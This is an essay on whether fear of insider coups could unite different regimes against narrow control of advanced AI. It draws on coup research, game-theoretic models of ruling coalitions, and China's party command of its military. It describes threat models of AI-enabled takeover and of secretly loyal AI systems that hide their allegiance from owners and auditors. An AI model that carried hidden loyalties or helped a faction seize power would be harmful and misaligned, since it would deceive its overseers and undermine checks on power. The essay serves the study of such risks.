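# Whether Fear of Insider Coups Could Unite Different Kinds of Regime Against Narrow Control of AI

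## What an insider seizure of AI would be

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside a state, often army officers, to remove those who hold executive power. A party-state such as China, in which one party stands above the government, the courts and the army, shares few ideas with a monarchy or a democracy about who ought to rule. But all of them have institutions meant to stop a faction, a firm or a group of officers from taking power from within. In an insider seizure of AI, a few people would take control of a state's most capable AI systems. If nobody could stop them, they might gain much of the power that a ruler now gets from an army or a civil service, without having to keep soldiers and officials on their side. The question is whether governments' fear of coups extends to this prospect, and whether it could lead governments that agree on little else to accept a common rule.

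A state might rely on one AI model, far more capable than anything else in the country, for cyber defence, intelligence analysis and part of its military planning. In a party-state, a faction preparing for a succession fight could put a loyalist in charge of the model and make it accept commands only from him. In a monarchy, one prince's security office could cut off the other branches of the family, whose requests would go unanswered. In a democracy, executives of the company that built the model could secretly keep control of it while ministers went on using it. In all three cases, the software would be the same, and the people who lost out would be depending on a system that now served somebody else, though they might be the last to learn of it.

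### Coups, self-coups and control of AI

Political scientists have disagreed for decades about which events count as coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares fourteen earlier studies and defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by members of the military or another elite within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet coup counts as a failure because it removed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three. The definition doesn't require deaths, and most attempts are bloodless.

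This definition has two gaps that matter for AI. Company executives are not part of the state apparatus, so if they used their model to drive out a president, Powell and Thyne would not call it a coup unless government officials or military officers helped lead it. The definition also leaves out rulers who take extra power for themselves, and Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list.

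A self-coup is a seizure of power by a ruler already in office, who overrides the bodies or colleagues that limit him. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 of them between 1950 and 2022. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted one on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and soldiers tried to get into the National Assembly. The attempt lasted a few hours. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, writing about Yoon in Asia Times, count a seizure as a self-coup only if it is illegal. They exclude Evo Morales of Bolivia, who got around presidential term limits in 2017 with the approval of the courts, because he followed a constitutional procedure, even though he may have damaged democracy.

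An *insider seizure of AI* happens when a faction, firm, agency or group of officers takes control of a state's most capable AI systems in violation of that state's rules. *Narrow control* exists when one person or a few people can direct the most capable AI systems and no one can stop them, whether or not they gained that control by breaking a rule.

An insider seizure and narrow control can each exist without the other. If a president's party passes a law putting the national AI model under his office alone, with no outside record of what he asks it to do, and the courts uphold the law, control is narrow but nobody has seized anything. If a military cyber unit defies orders and copies the model onto its own machines, it has carried out an insider seizure. But if several other agencies and companies in the country run systems just as good, control is not narrow, because the unit's rivals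 can still find it and shut it down.

A rule against seizure would restrain challengers, but a rule against narrow control would also restrain whoever holds the top office now, so a ruler might sign the first and refuse the second. Rulers in more than one kind of regime have also often concentrated power by lawful means. *Incumbent takeovers*, a journal article presenting data on rulers who expand their own power, gives Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Xi Jinping in China as its recent examples. Most of the danger described in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) also involves heads of government, partly because the head of an AI company would first have to overcome a state with the means to stop him.

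### Why plotters have needed accomplices

To succeed, a general who announces a coup must also get soldiers to expect one another to obey him. Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought explains why in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight their own comrades, and if a struggle comes they want to be on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Before a coup, even soldiers who despise the government obey it, because they correctly expect their colleagues to arrest anyone who doesn't. Obedience to the plotters would sustain itself in the same way once soldiers expected it of one another.

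Coup plotters have to shift the army from backing the government to backing the coup, so they capture radio stations and calmly announce that the senior generals support them and the old government has fallen. Sometimes they gather the top commanders in a room, declare that everyone present has already agreed, and see whether anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most soldiers would rather keep the old government, as long as those soldiers don't find out that they are the majority.

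A coup can succeed with very few active participants. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites figures of sixty soldiers for the 1967 coup that deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten for the 1981 coup in Ghana. These small groups succeeded because everyone else who was armed let them, and attempts collapse when others resist. According to Powell and Thyne, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in his 1962 attempt because he lacked support across the military. In Seoul, all 190 legislators present voted to end Yoon's martial law, including 18 from his own party. Chin and Wright's data in Asia Times show that more than four in five self-coups by elected leaders succeed, against about half of ordinary coups, and that most of the failures come when military and party elites defect. An incumbent probably does better because many of his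 accomplices already work for him.

Cooperation matters after the takeover too. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana. It could not run the country without people who no longer wanted to help, and dissatisfaction was so widespread that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic regime.

AI could weaken this dependence at every stage. Machines could replace soldiers who would refuse an illegal order, officials who would stall, and eventually workers who would strike. Davidson told AXRP that a minority of systems loyal to the plotter would be enough if the rest stayed passive during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make military AI safe by making it neutral, since ten soldiers in Ghana relied on a neutral majority.

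### Three routes

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. They assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Such systems were well beyond what existed when they published in April 2025.

*Singular loyalty* means AI systems that openly obey one leader and not the law or the institution, as in the party-state example. The report does not predict that AI systems will be slavishly loyal by default, and it expects considerable pressure against such loyalty, especially in armies. It warns, however, that a leader can have respectable reasons to ask for obedience. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces. Under threat of war, a military might field systems trained to follow both the law and the commander, with no guidance on which comes first when the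 two conflict. The right behaviour is also hard to specify. If a court and a president disagree about whether an order is legal, somebody has to decide whose judgment the system should accept. Leaders may also want obedient systems for everyday reasons, years before any of them thinks of using the systems to stay in power.

*Secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its declared users or owners. Davidson and colleagues compare it to a human spy. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also be behind it. The danger grows once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because few humans would be watching and one compromised generation could pass its loyalty to the next. The evidence for secret loyalty is thinner than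 for singular loyalty. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but in April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to corrupt a prominent system unnoticed. Detection methods should also improve, but they may not improve enough, because auditors may have to inspect a company's best model with much weaker tools than the company has.

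*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use AI capabilities that everyone else lacks, as the prince's office did. Even without robots in the army or AI in the ministries, a small group with far better advice on strategy, law, propaganda and hacking than its opponents could carry out a familiar kind of coup or self-coup. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow because the cost of building the best models keeps rising, a project that automates its own research may pull away from its rivals, and governments may merge projects for security. Within each project, fewer people will be allowed to use the more dangerous models, as a precaution against terrorists and foreign spies. This precaution can itself produce narrow control, because the chief executive or head of state is best placed to demand an exception.

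These routes reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can more easily plant hidden loyalties in the systems that workforce builds for others.

Davidson and colleagues state that their account of the threat does not depend on a state's political system, and that someone could use advanced AI to seize a democracy or an autocracy. They add that an autocrat could use many of the same techniques to tighten his hold. However, they wrote their remedies for democracies, while saying that many of the principles apply more widely. They would share access to powerful AI with journalists and legislators from several parties, among others, which offers little to a politburo or a royal court looking for protection from its own members.

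### How hard it would be

Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, thinks people who write about AI takeovers badly underestimate armies. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) is about rogue AI, meaning systems that turn on everyone, including their makers. He argues that such an AI could overthrow a government only if it had that goal, could physically defeat or deter militaries, and was given the means by careless humans. It would then have to capture the existing arsenal, build its own, or persuade or frighten the armed forces into standing down.

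Most of Steckler's case is about hardware. The US military has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and people guard and operate its equipment, most of which is not connected to the internet. He was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and says that AI agents in full control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and need people to launch them. Replacing all this would be slow in an organisation that used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He grants that each obstacle could be overcome, but argues that the odds compound. With five independent hurdles, each with even odds, the chance of clearing them all is about 3 percent.

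Others who follow the military also see slow change. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, finds little sign of a revolution in white-collar automation at the Pentagon. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that drones were still largely remote controlled and that the shift to war at machine speed would take decades. But he also thinks competition could push militaries to hand control to machines.

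The argument about hardware also applies, almost unchanged, to a state's own insiders. A plotter who hopes to replace soldiers with loyal machines, openly or secretly, must wait until those machines are available. If the drones need crews, he must still persuade soldiers that everyone else has already joined, as in a conventional coup.

The rest of the objection is weaker when the plotter is human. People clearly have the motive, since plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. An insider doesn't need careless strangers to hand him the means, because he may be the official who decides what the army buys and whom it obeys. Coup leaders have also always got armed forces to stand down, though this sounds far-fetched for a rogue program. One insider with the right office clears several of Steckler's hurdles at once, so their odds can't be multiplied as if they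 were independent. Steckler's figures also describe the largest and most scattered militaries. A ruler's guard force in a small capital would be much quicker to automate.

The objection barely affects exclusive access, which needs no automated army. But a group that has only exclusive access still needs people to act on the AI's advice. For the next several years, then, a plot in which AI helps a few insiders win over or outmanoeuvre the others is a more credible danger than one that needs no accomplices, which is further off. Rulers who want limits therefore have some time to agree on them.

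### The argument in four steps

Party-states, monarchies and democracies have no known shared official position on insider seizure of AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest that even the most powerful leaders have reason to want protection from AI-enabled coups, but this is an inference by theorists, which is weaker evidence than a government's own statements or the design of its institutions. The argument for common ground has four steps, all of which must hold.

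1. **Each regime fears insiders.** Party-states, monarchies and democracies must each have a real and lasting fear of people within their own ranks, visible in what they write down and in how they arrange their armies, parties, courts and companies.
2. **The fear extends to AI.** Rulers must see control of an AI system as something an insider could turn against them. Institutions designed to watch generals may pay no attention to a data centre.
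3. **The fears overlap.** A politburo may have a general in mind, a king his cousin, and a parliament the president. There must be some conduct that all of them would want to forbid, whoever the culprit.
4. **The overlap can carry a rule.** Incumbents must be willing to accept a rule that might one day bind them, and other states must have some way of telling whether they keep it.

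## Why members of a ruling group restrain one another

In most dictatorships, the ruler's colleagues could remove him if enough of them acted together, and he could remove most of them one at a time. No court can enforce the bargains they make. Some of these groups still hold together for decades, partly because a member who helps purge a colleague may be purged next.

### Three factions

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this reason for restraint in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member of a ruling coalition, meaning the people whose joint support keeps a government in power, has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the coalition's power can expel the rest. Expelled members never return, and those who stay get a bigger share of the spoils, so everyone would prefer a smaller coalition. But nobody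 can make a binding promise, so a group that has just expelled a rival can then turn on its own members.

Suppose a security service has a power of 3, a party secretariat has 4 and an army has 5. Any two of them could expel the third. The service and the secretariat together have 7 against the army's 5, but once the army is gone, the secretariat can expel the service, 4 to 3. The service foresees this and refuses to join. Both would also refuse to join the army, because it would outweigh whichever one remained. All three therefore stay, even if they dislike one another and don't believe in collective leadership.

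Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the army gains control of the state's best AI systems and its power rises from 5 to 8. The other two members have only 7 between them, so the army expels both and rules alone. A rise to 6 would have left them as safe as before, because together they would still have outweighed the army. They lose that safety once its power passes 7, so if they want a limit on the army's AI, they have to get it before then, while the army still looks harmless.

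Spreading AI evenly might not protect the factions. If the security service gains instead and its power rises from 3 to 4, the secretariat has 4 and the army has 5. The service and the secretariat can then expel the army, the strongest faction, by 8 to 5. Neither can expel the other afterwards, and each one's share of power rises from 4/13 to half. If all three factions have a power of 4, any two can safely expel the third.

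These last examples depend on an exact tie. With 4 and 4.1, the weaker partner would again fear being purged next. But two unequal factions can also be safe with each other if a purge takes more than a bare majority. Suppose it takes more than two-thirds of the power, and the factions again have 3, 4 and 5. The secretariat and the army together have 9 of the 12, so they can expel the service. The army then has only 5 of the remaining 9, too little to expel the secretariat. Here, making purges harder removes the weakest faction's protection, because the other two no longer have to fear each other.

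A ruling group's stability also depends on its size. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin show that when members have roughly but not exactly equal power and a majority can expel the rest, only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last. A group of four is unstable because any three members can expel the fourth and then form a stable group of three.

The model is very stylised, since it assumes that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is, which has never been true of a politburo. Its general picture is familiar, though. Egorov and Sonin's survey of the field, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), describes research arguing that many non-democracies are normally a balance between factions that cannot defeat one another, rather than the unconstrained rule of one person. To restrain a leader, factions also have to be able to act together. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't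 constrain*, argues that even where a dictator shares power widely, the members of his regime can lose their influence over him if they lack cohesion. Resistance is dangerous for whoever starts it and benefits everyone else in the group, so each member is tempted to leave it to the others.

### Sharing power under threat of revolt

The coalition model treats the factions' strengths as fixed, but a real ruler tries to increase his own. Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, studies a dictator who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. The result can be a contested dictatorship, in which the threat still restrains him, or an established one, in which he has accumulated so much power that it no longer does.

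Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, work out how large a revolt has to be. Suppose that governing takes 60 percent of all the power in the country and the ruler controls 20 percent himself. He recruits allies who hold another 40, which leaves 40 outside the government. A challenger who rallies all the outsiders needs 20 more, so half of the ruler's allies must defect. In general, the fraction that must defect is

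(2κ − 1) / (κ − λ),

where κ is the share of power needed to govern and λ is the share the ruler controls. If the ruler's own share rises to 30 percent, two-thirds of his allies have to defect. At 40 percent, all of them do. Above 40 percent, everyone else in the country put together falls short of 60, and no government can form without him.

At that point the ruler still can't govern alone. His allies could paralyse the government by walking out, but they couldn't replace it. This matters for the timing of any limit on AI. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson says the decisive change comes when AI and robots can fully replace people in the army and the government, because a leader whose AI merely assists people still depends on them. By Boix and Svolik's arithmetic, the allies could lose the power to restrain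 him well before then. An AI system that moved a ruler from 20 percent to a little over 40 would be enough, even if he still needed many officials and soldiers.

An ally in this model decides whether to rebel by estimating what a challenger would give him. He rebels if the estimate is higher than

ρ(r + b),

where ρ is the fraction of allies that must join for the revolt to succeed, r is the punishment for a failed revolt and b is what the ruler pays for loyalty. A ruler can therefore protect himself by paying more or by punishing more. If AI gives him more power of his own, ρ rises and he can afford to do less of both.

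Secrecy makes the bargain more fragile. Only the ruler knows how much there is to share, and when he reports a bad year, his allies can't tell a real crisis from theft. To keep him honest, they have to threaten revolt every time he reports one, so an honest ruler may be overthrown during a crisis. Boix and Svolik argue that dictators accept politburos, councils and legislatures partly for this reason. If the allies meet regularly under known rules and see the accounts, they have less cause for suspicion, and both sides are safer.

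But a council can't replace the threat of revolt. Suppose the allies receive 40 percent of the benefits of ruling, four years in five are good, and a revolt succeeds half the time. In Boix and Svolik's formulas, a ruler without a council will keep his word if he values next year's benefits at least 67 percent as much as this year's. With a council, the threshold falls to about 63 percent, so somewhat less patient rulers also keep their word. If only one revolt in ten succeeds and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 91 percent without a council and 89 percent with one, so even with a council, only an unusually patient ruler would keep his word.

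The Soviet Politburo is the main historical case. From 1919 until the purges of 1936 to 1938, its members generally followed formal rules about membership, agenda and decisions. By the end of the purges, Stalin was too strong for his colleagues to unseat. The rules hardly changed, but he now made the important decisions with four to eight people he chose, often late at night and without records. When his health declined and he was away from Moscow more often, the others began meeting without him, 39 times in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952, with regular procedures and agendas. They restored collective leadership after he died. In 1957 several of them tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev because they suspected he was preparing to eliminate them. They failed, but they had noticed what he was doing and been able to act.

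A committee that oversees a state's most capable AI systems could lose its power as Stalin's Politburo did. It might keep meeting, with its rules intact, long after its members could no longer stop the man they were overseeing.

Boix and Svolik assume that a dictatorship has no independent authority to enforce the bargain. Democracies enforce such bargains through courts, legislatures and elections, so members of a democratic government don't normally need to threaten a revolt. But those institutions also depend on officials and soldiers to carry out their decisions, and an AI system that took orders only from the president would weaken them in much the same way.

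### The guardianship dilemma

An armed force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and rulers have good reason to worry about it. Egorov and Sonin quote Svolik's estimate that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) describes the 303 more narrowly, as rulers who left office by unconstitutional means.

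McMahon and Slantchev think a foreign enemy gives a general a reason not to stage a coup, because he would take over the war along with the government. In their model, he must defeat the ruler's guards and then the enemy, and power is no use to him if he loses the war. The traditional view, which they think overlooks this, is that a foreign enemy makes a coup more likely because it forces the ruler to build a bigger army.

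Suppose the general's forces are four times as strong as the palace guard, so a coup succeeds 80 percent of the time. Ruling is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth 0.4, and attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 0.2 whatever happens. Whether he stays loyal then depends on the enemy's strength, measured on a scale where the guard's is 1 and his is 4.

| Strength of enemy | General's chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
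|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.00 |

In one model, a general rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong. A ruler who knows the enemy's strength can adjust the army's budget and choose a general from a group that already does well under the regime. She then never faces a coup in the model, though she may have to leave the army too weak for the war. She also picks the most competent general available and gives him fewer resources, which contradicts the common claim that dictators protect themselves by promoting loyal but incompetent officers.

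In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. If the ruler expects a small threat, she funds a small army, which stays loyal but may lose a big war. If she expects a large threat and is wrong, she has given a strong army to a general with little to fear from abroad. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about foreign threats endangers rulers more than the threats themselves.

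They wrote about soldiers, but a similar gap could open between a ruler and the agency or company that runs the state's AI. Its staff would probably know much better than the ruler how serious foreign cyberattacks are, and would certainly know better what their own systems can do. A ruler who gave them more computing power because of an exaggerated threat would repeat the mistake of overfunding an army. AI could also make a real enemy less of a deterrent to coups. If the general's strength in the example above rises from 4 to 9, a coup succeeds 90 percent of the time and he has a 43 percent chance against the enemy of strength 12. A coup is then worth about 0.19 to him and loyalty about 0.17, so the enemy no longer keeps him loyal.

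Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds a second kind of disloyalty, in which the army stays in barracks when a crowd fills the capital. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the ruler, even if they would never stage a coup. In Paine's account, only a radical movement that threatens the whole elite makes a competent army reliably loyal. In his earlier article, *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma* (2020), Paine argues that a ruler who expands the army against the masses may have to bring in more elite factions, which then become a coup threat. An exception is when the elites also fear mass rule, as Malaysian business elites feared communism.

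A ruler in this position would find obedient machines very attractive. They would not stay in barracks when ordered out, and he could expand his forces without giving a rival faction any guns. So fear of insiders doesn't by itself make a ruler want limits on AI, and it may instead make him want AI that is loyal only to him. The people around him have much more reason to object, because their ability to withhold help has kept them safe.

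### What a ban is worth

Whether members of a ruling group would accept a ban on narrow control depends on what they think would happen without one. Davidson and colleagues appeal to the veil of ignorance, an idea from moral philosophy in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. If you don't know whether you will seize power or lose it, you have good reason to prefer that nobody be able to seize it.

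If a faction values sole control at 100, a share of power at 40 and exclusion at 0, a ban that guarantees it a share is worth 40. Without the ban, a faction whose chance of winning is *p* can expect 100*p*, so it prefers the ban when *p* is below 0.4. Three factions with equal chances would each expect about 33 without the ban, so all three would sign it.

Real factions usually have some idea of their chances of winning. If those chances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the two weaker factions each expect 20 without the ban and favour it, while the strongest expects 60 and does not. The strongest faction is probably also best able to block the ban.

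The two weaker factions could try to win the strongest faction's consent by offering it a larger share of power. Three shares of 40 add up to 120, which is more than the 100 that a single winner would get. If power can be divided unevenly, the strongest faction could take 64 and the others 28 each, and all three would do better than by fighting. But this deal has the weakness Boix and Svolik identified. The strongest faction has to believe that the others will keep giving it the larger share, and the others have to believe that it will not accept that share now and seize control later. No outside authority can guarantee either promise, and if AI is shifting the balance of power in the meantime, both promises become less believable every year.

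Overconfidence makes agreement harder. If each of three evenly matched factions puts its own chance of winning at 0.45, all three reject a ban that would benefit them all. Their estimates add up to 1.35, so they can't all be right, but the factions may not notice. AI makes such mistakes more likely because its capabilities change fast and a faction can't easily check what its rivals' systems can do.

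Risk aversion can strengthen the argument more than moderate overconfidence weakens it. Losing a power struggle often means prison or death, which is much worse than having no share of power. If exclusion is worth −100 instead of 0, a faction prefers the ban whenever its chance of winning is below 0.7, so even the strongest faction, with a chance of 0.6, would now sign. However, rulers and their rivals may be less cautious than this, because people who reach the top of a dictatorship have usually taken large risks to get there.

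AI also changes the payoffs, in ways that could make the ban either less or more appealing. A winner who didn't need allies could keep everything that rulers now spend on their support. If that raised the value of sole control from 100 to 250, and exclusion were again worth 0, the ban would appeal only to factions with less than a 16 percent chance of winning, and even the two weaker factions would prefer to gamble. But a ruler with an army of machines that obeyed him might never have to let his defeated rivals back in, which makes losing worse. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. A faction would probably want the ban if it cared mostly about survival, but might not if it cared mostly about what it could do with total control.

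### Striking first

So far each faction has chosen between a ban that works and a fight that everyone joins, but in practice it has to decide while unsure whether its rivals will obey the ban. Fear of a rival's coup may then give a faction reason to stage its own, or at least to put allies in charge of the AI before the rival does, so that its own side wins if anyone seizes power.

Suppose a faction has a 0.3 chance of winning if it strikes first, and will lose everything if a rival strikes while it waits. It prefers a reliable ban, which gives it 40, to a coup, which gives it 30. But if it puts the chance of a rival striking at *q*, waiting is worth only 40(1 − *q*). A faction that sincerely supports the ban will therefore strike first if it thinks *q* is above 0.25, and its rivals may be making the same calculation about it. This is the most serious problem for the veil-of-ignorance argument,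 because distrust alone can cause it, even without ambition or overconfidence.

Davidson argues that no small group has complete control at present. He told the Future of Life Institute that preventing a coup is in everyone's interest, and that people who know the danger and the steps leading to it can keep one another in check. In the example, if each faction can see that its rivals are not preparing an attack, *q* stays low and waiting remains the better choice. He also suggests building part of this check into AI systems by having them follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people instead of obeying every order from a president or chief executive.

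Another reason not to strike first is that most of those who try will lose, since only one faction can end up in sole control. Even a member who helps his own side win may no longer be useful once it has won, like the security service in the three-faction example. Putting a loyalist in charge of the model doesn't solve this, because a loyalist with that much power is a guardian, and the ruler then has to worry about him.

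These are good reasons for a cautious faction to prefer mutual restraint, but they hold only if the factions can watch one another. Moving troops into the capital is hard to hide, but a rival might see no sign of a secret loyalty inside an AI system. A suspicious faction could then estimate *q* at more than one in four even if nobody was plotting. Davidson's answer is therefore strongest now, while a plotter still needs many people who might talk, and it will weaken as AI takes over those people's work.

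## How party-states guard against factions, generals and firms

The Chinese Communist Party deals with the guardianship dilemma by making the People's Liberation Army the party's own army, under the command of party leaders. Mao Zedong laid down the rule in 1938 that the party commands the gun, and the gun must never command the party. Today's leaders call this the party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces. The Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior members, reaffirmed it in the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (Xinhua, 2024).

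### How the party commands the army

Orders start with the Central Military Commission, which runs all of China's armed forces. Xi Jinping chairs it, and the other members, normally six senior officers, can advise him but can't outvote him. The party's "chairman responsibility system" gives him supreme decision-making power over the military, as Commersant's *China's military says top general undermined Xi Jinping's authority* explains. The party wrote the chairman's overall responsibility into its constitution in 2017, according to a party text in China Daily (2017).

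Most larger units have two leaders, a commander and a political commissar. The commander directs training and operations. The commissar runs the party organisation inside the unit, oversees political education and strongly influences promotions. Important decisions go through the unit's party committee, which includes both leaders. A commander who wanted to march on the capital would need his commissar to join him or keep quiet, and the commissar reports through a separate chain that ends in the commission's Political Work Department.

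Party discipline is meant to catch misconduct that commissars miss or take part in. The commission has its own inspectors, who can open a case against even the most senior officer if the commission and the Central Committee approve. If they find against him, the party expels him and passes his case to military prosecutors, and only then does it go to court.

Party leaders present this self-policing as a strength. In Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), the Central Committee claims to have found two ways to escape the cycle in which regimes rise and fall, through the people's oversight of government and through the party's own "self-reform". Xi (2021), in *Strengthen Party Self-Governance as an Ongoing Mission*, the published text of a January 2018 speech, conceded that supervising oneself is hard and compared it to Goldbach's conjecture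 in mathematics. An article in China Leadership Monitor is more sceptical, noting that the party has suppressed a free press, civil society and independent courts, which help other countries contain corruption.

The controls have also failed, by the party's own account. In a 2021 resolution on its history, the party described its leadership of the army under Xi's predecessors as "obviously lacking", The Hindu reported.

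### The generals removed in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 China's legislature removed Admiral Miao Hua, the former head of the Political Work Department, from the Central Military Commission. On 17 October the defence ministry announced that the party and the army had expelled him and eight others, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission and a member of the Politburo. Xinhua's *China expels 9 senior officials, former officials from CPC, military* (2025) lists the charges as serious violations of party discipline and suspected crimes in office involving exceptionally large sums of money.

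On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced an investigation into the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and into Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Zhang was China's highest-ranking professional soldier, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. An editorial in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, then accused the two men of trampling on the chairman responsibility system and of encouraging political and corruption problems that endangered the party's hold on power (reproduced in full in Erickson 2026, *Breaking News Bombshell! Official Confirmation*).

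The legislature stripped both men of their state posts on 28 August, according to Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026). On 21 September the Politburo approved their expulsion from the party. Investigators had concluded that Zhang and Liu formed "self-serving cliques", were disloyal and dishonest to the party, and took huge bribes for helping others win promotion, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

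The Central Committee endorsed 33 expulsions when it met in late October. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin were still active on the seven-member commission. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore told Loo that the party had expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members, which is unprecedented since China's reforms began in the late 1970s. The purges began before 2025. By Erickson's count, Xi removed at least 80 senior officers, of three-star rank or one rank below, between 2012 and January 2026.

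The published charges do not include planning a coup. Outside analysts have offered other explanations, with varying support. Tang (2025), in *Cronyism and Failed Promotions*, infers from the October 2025 statement that He, Miao and the others fell over factionalism in appointments, and notes that many of them had served together in the same part of the army. The Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations* attributes Zhang's fall to a disagreement with Xi about how to develop the military. Trivium China's *Xi takes down top generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli* cites a Wall Street Journal report that senior officers were told in a briefing that Zhang was suspected of forming political cliques. The official findings later included much the same accusation, but Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, cautions that even the internal official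 story is not always true. The charges are good evidence that Xi saw these generals as a rival centre of loyalty, but they are not evidence of a foiled plot.

Bribery in an army is hard to separate from disloyalty. A general who sells promotions ends up with dozens of officers who owe their rank to him and could be ruined if he fell. He may only have wanted the money, but he has built the sort of network a coup would need. An official who chose the administrators of a state's AI systems would build a similar network.

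The purges also reached the people whose job was to keep everyone else loyal, and adding more such people doesn't help much if they belong to the network. The nine men expelled in October 2025 included Miao, his former Political Work Department deputy He Hongjun, and a former political commissar of the navy.

Xi's removal of his two most senior generals within four months shows how strong his position is against the officers, but it is much weaker evidence on whether anyone could restrain him. Khrushchev's colleagues were able to try to remove him in 1957, whereas the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, now consists of Xi and one general, who also holds a post overseeing the army's internal discipline. If Xi fell seriously ill, control of the army's AI systems would be very valuable to any faction in the weeks that followed.

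### Party command over military AI

No known official Chinese text describes a faction, a company or a group of officers seizing AI. The closest is Xi's 2018 speech warning of cliques with shared political and economic interests "attempting to usurp Party and state power", but that warning doesn't mention AI. The *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2026), adopted in October 2026 and published by Beijing Review, claims that party leaders have removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military", which also refers to people. China's rejection of an insider seizure of AI therefore has to be inferred from its institutions.

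For the army, it is fairly safe to infer that the chairman responsibility system covers AI, because an officer's duty to obey the chairman doesn't depend on the weapon. A general who took over a military AI system against Xi's orders would violate that system as plainly as if he had taken over a tank division, and the party wouldn't need a new rule to punish him.

The party is much less certain to notice in time. For years, Chinese military writers have discussed "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI does much of the sensing and planning. They commonly hold that people should keep the final decision to use force. This principle guards against a machine that acts on its own, but it doesn't specify which person the machine should obey, so a general who had made the army's AI obey only him could truthfully claim that a human was in control.

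Commissars are poorly equipped to prevent a coup that uses automated weapons. A commissar can lecture an officer, read his file and block his promotion, but none of that works on software. He also relies on soldiers to tell him about a plot. Suppose drones run by 30 operators and engineers replace a brigade of 3,000 soldiers. A plotter then has to win over a hundredth as many people, and the commissar loses nearly all his potential informers. He would also have to rely on some of the same engineers to check whether the drones' software had been secretly built to obey a plotter.

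Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, calls the engineers who run an autocrat's AI systems "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. He and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argue that AI lets an autocrat watch his subordinates more closely and replace some of them, but leaves him dependent on a small technical staff whose work he can't evaluate. These engineers decide which threats the system flags and what the ruler sees. During a revolt, they could delay an alert by a few hours. Party inspectors have long experience of investigating bribery but would struggle to recognise this kind of betrayal, because a delayed alert can look like an ordinary fault.

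### Keeping companies subordinate

Gunitsky points out that private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu, rather than party or state agencies, build most of China's frontier AI models. The party's control of the army therefore guards against only part of the threat.

The party has several ways of controlling companies. Its constitution calls for a party cell in any workplace with at least three full members. State investors can buy a small stake with unusual influence, as in 2021, when a state-backed firm took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI capable of swaying opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Founders who defy officials risk losing control of their companies. In November 2020, less than two weeks after Jack Ma publicly criticised financial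 regulation, regulators stopped his company Ant Group from listing on the stock market, and he later gave up control of the company.

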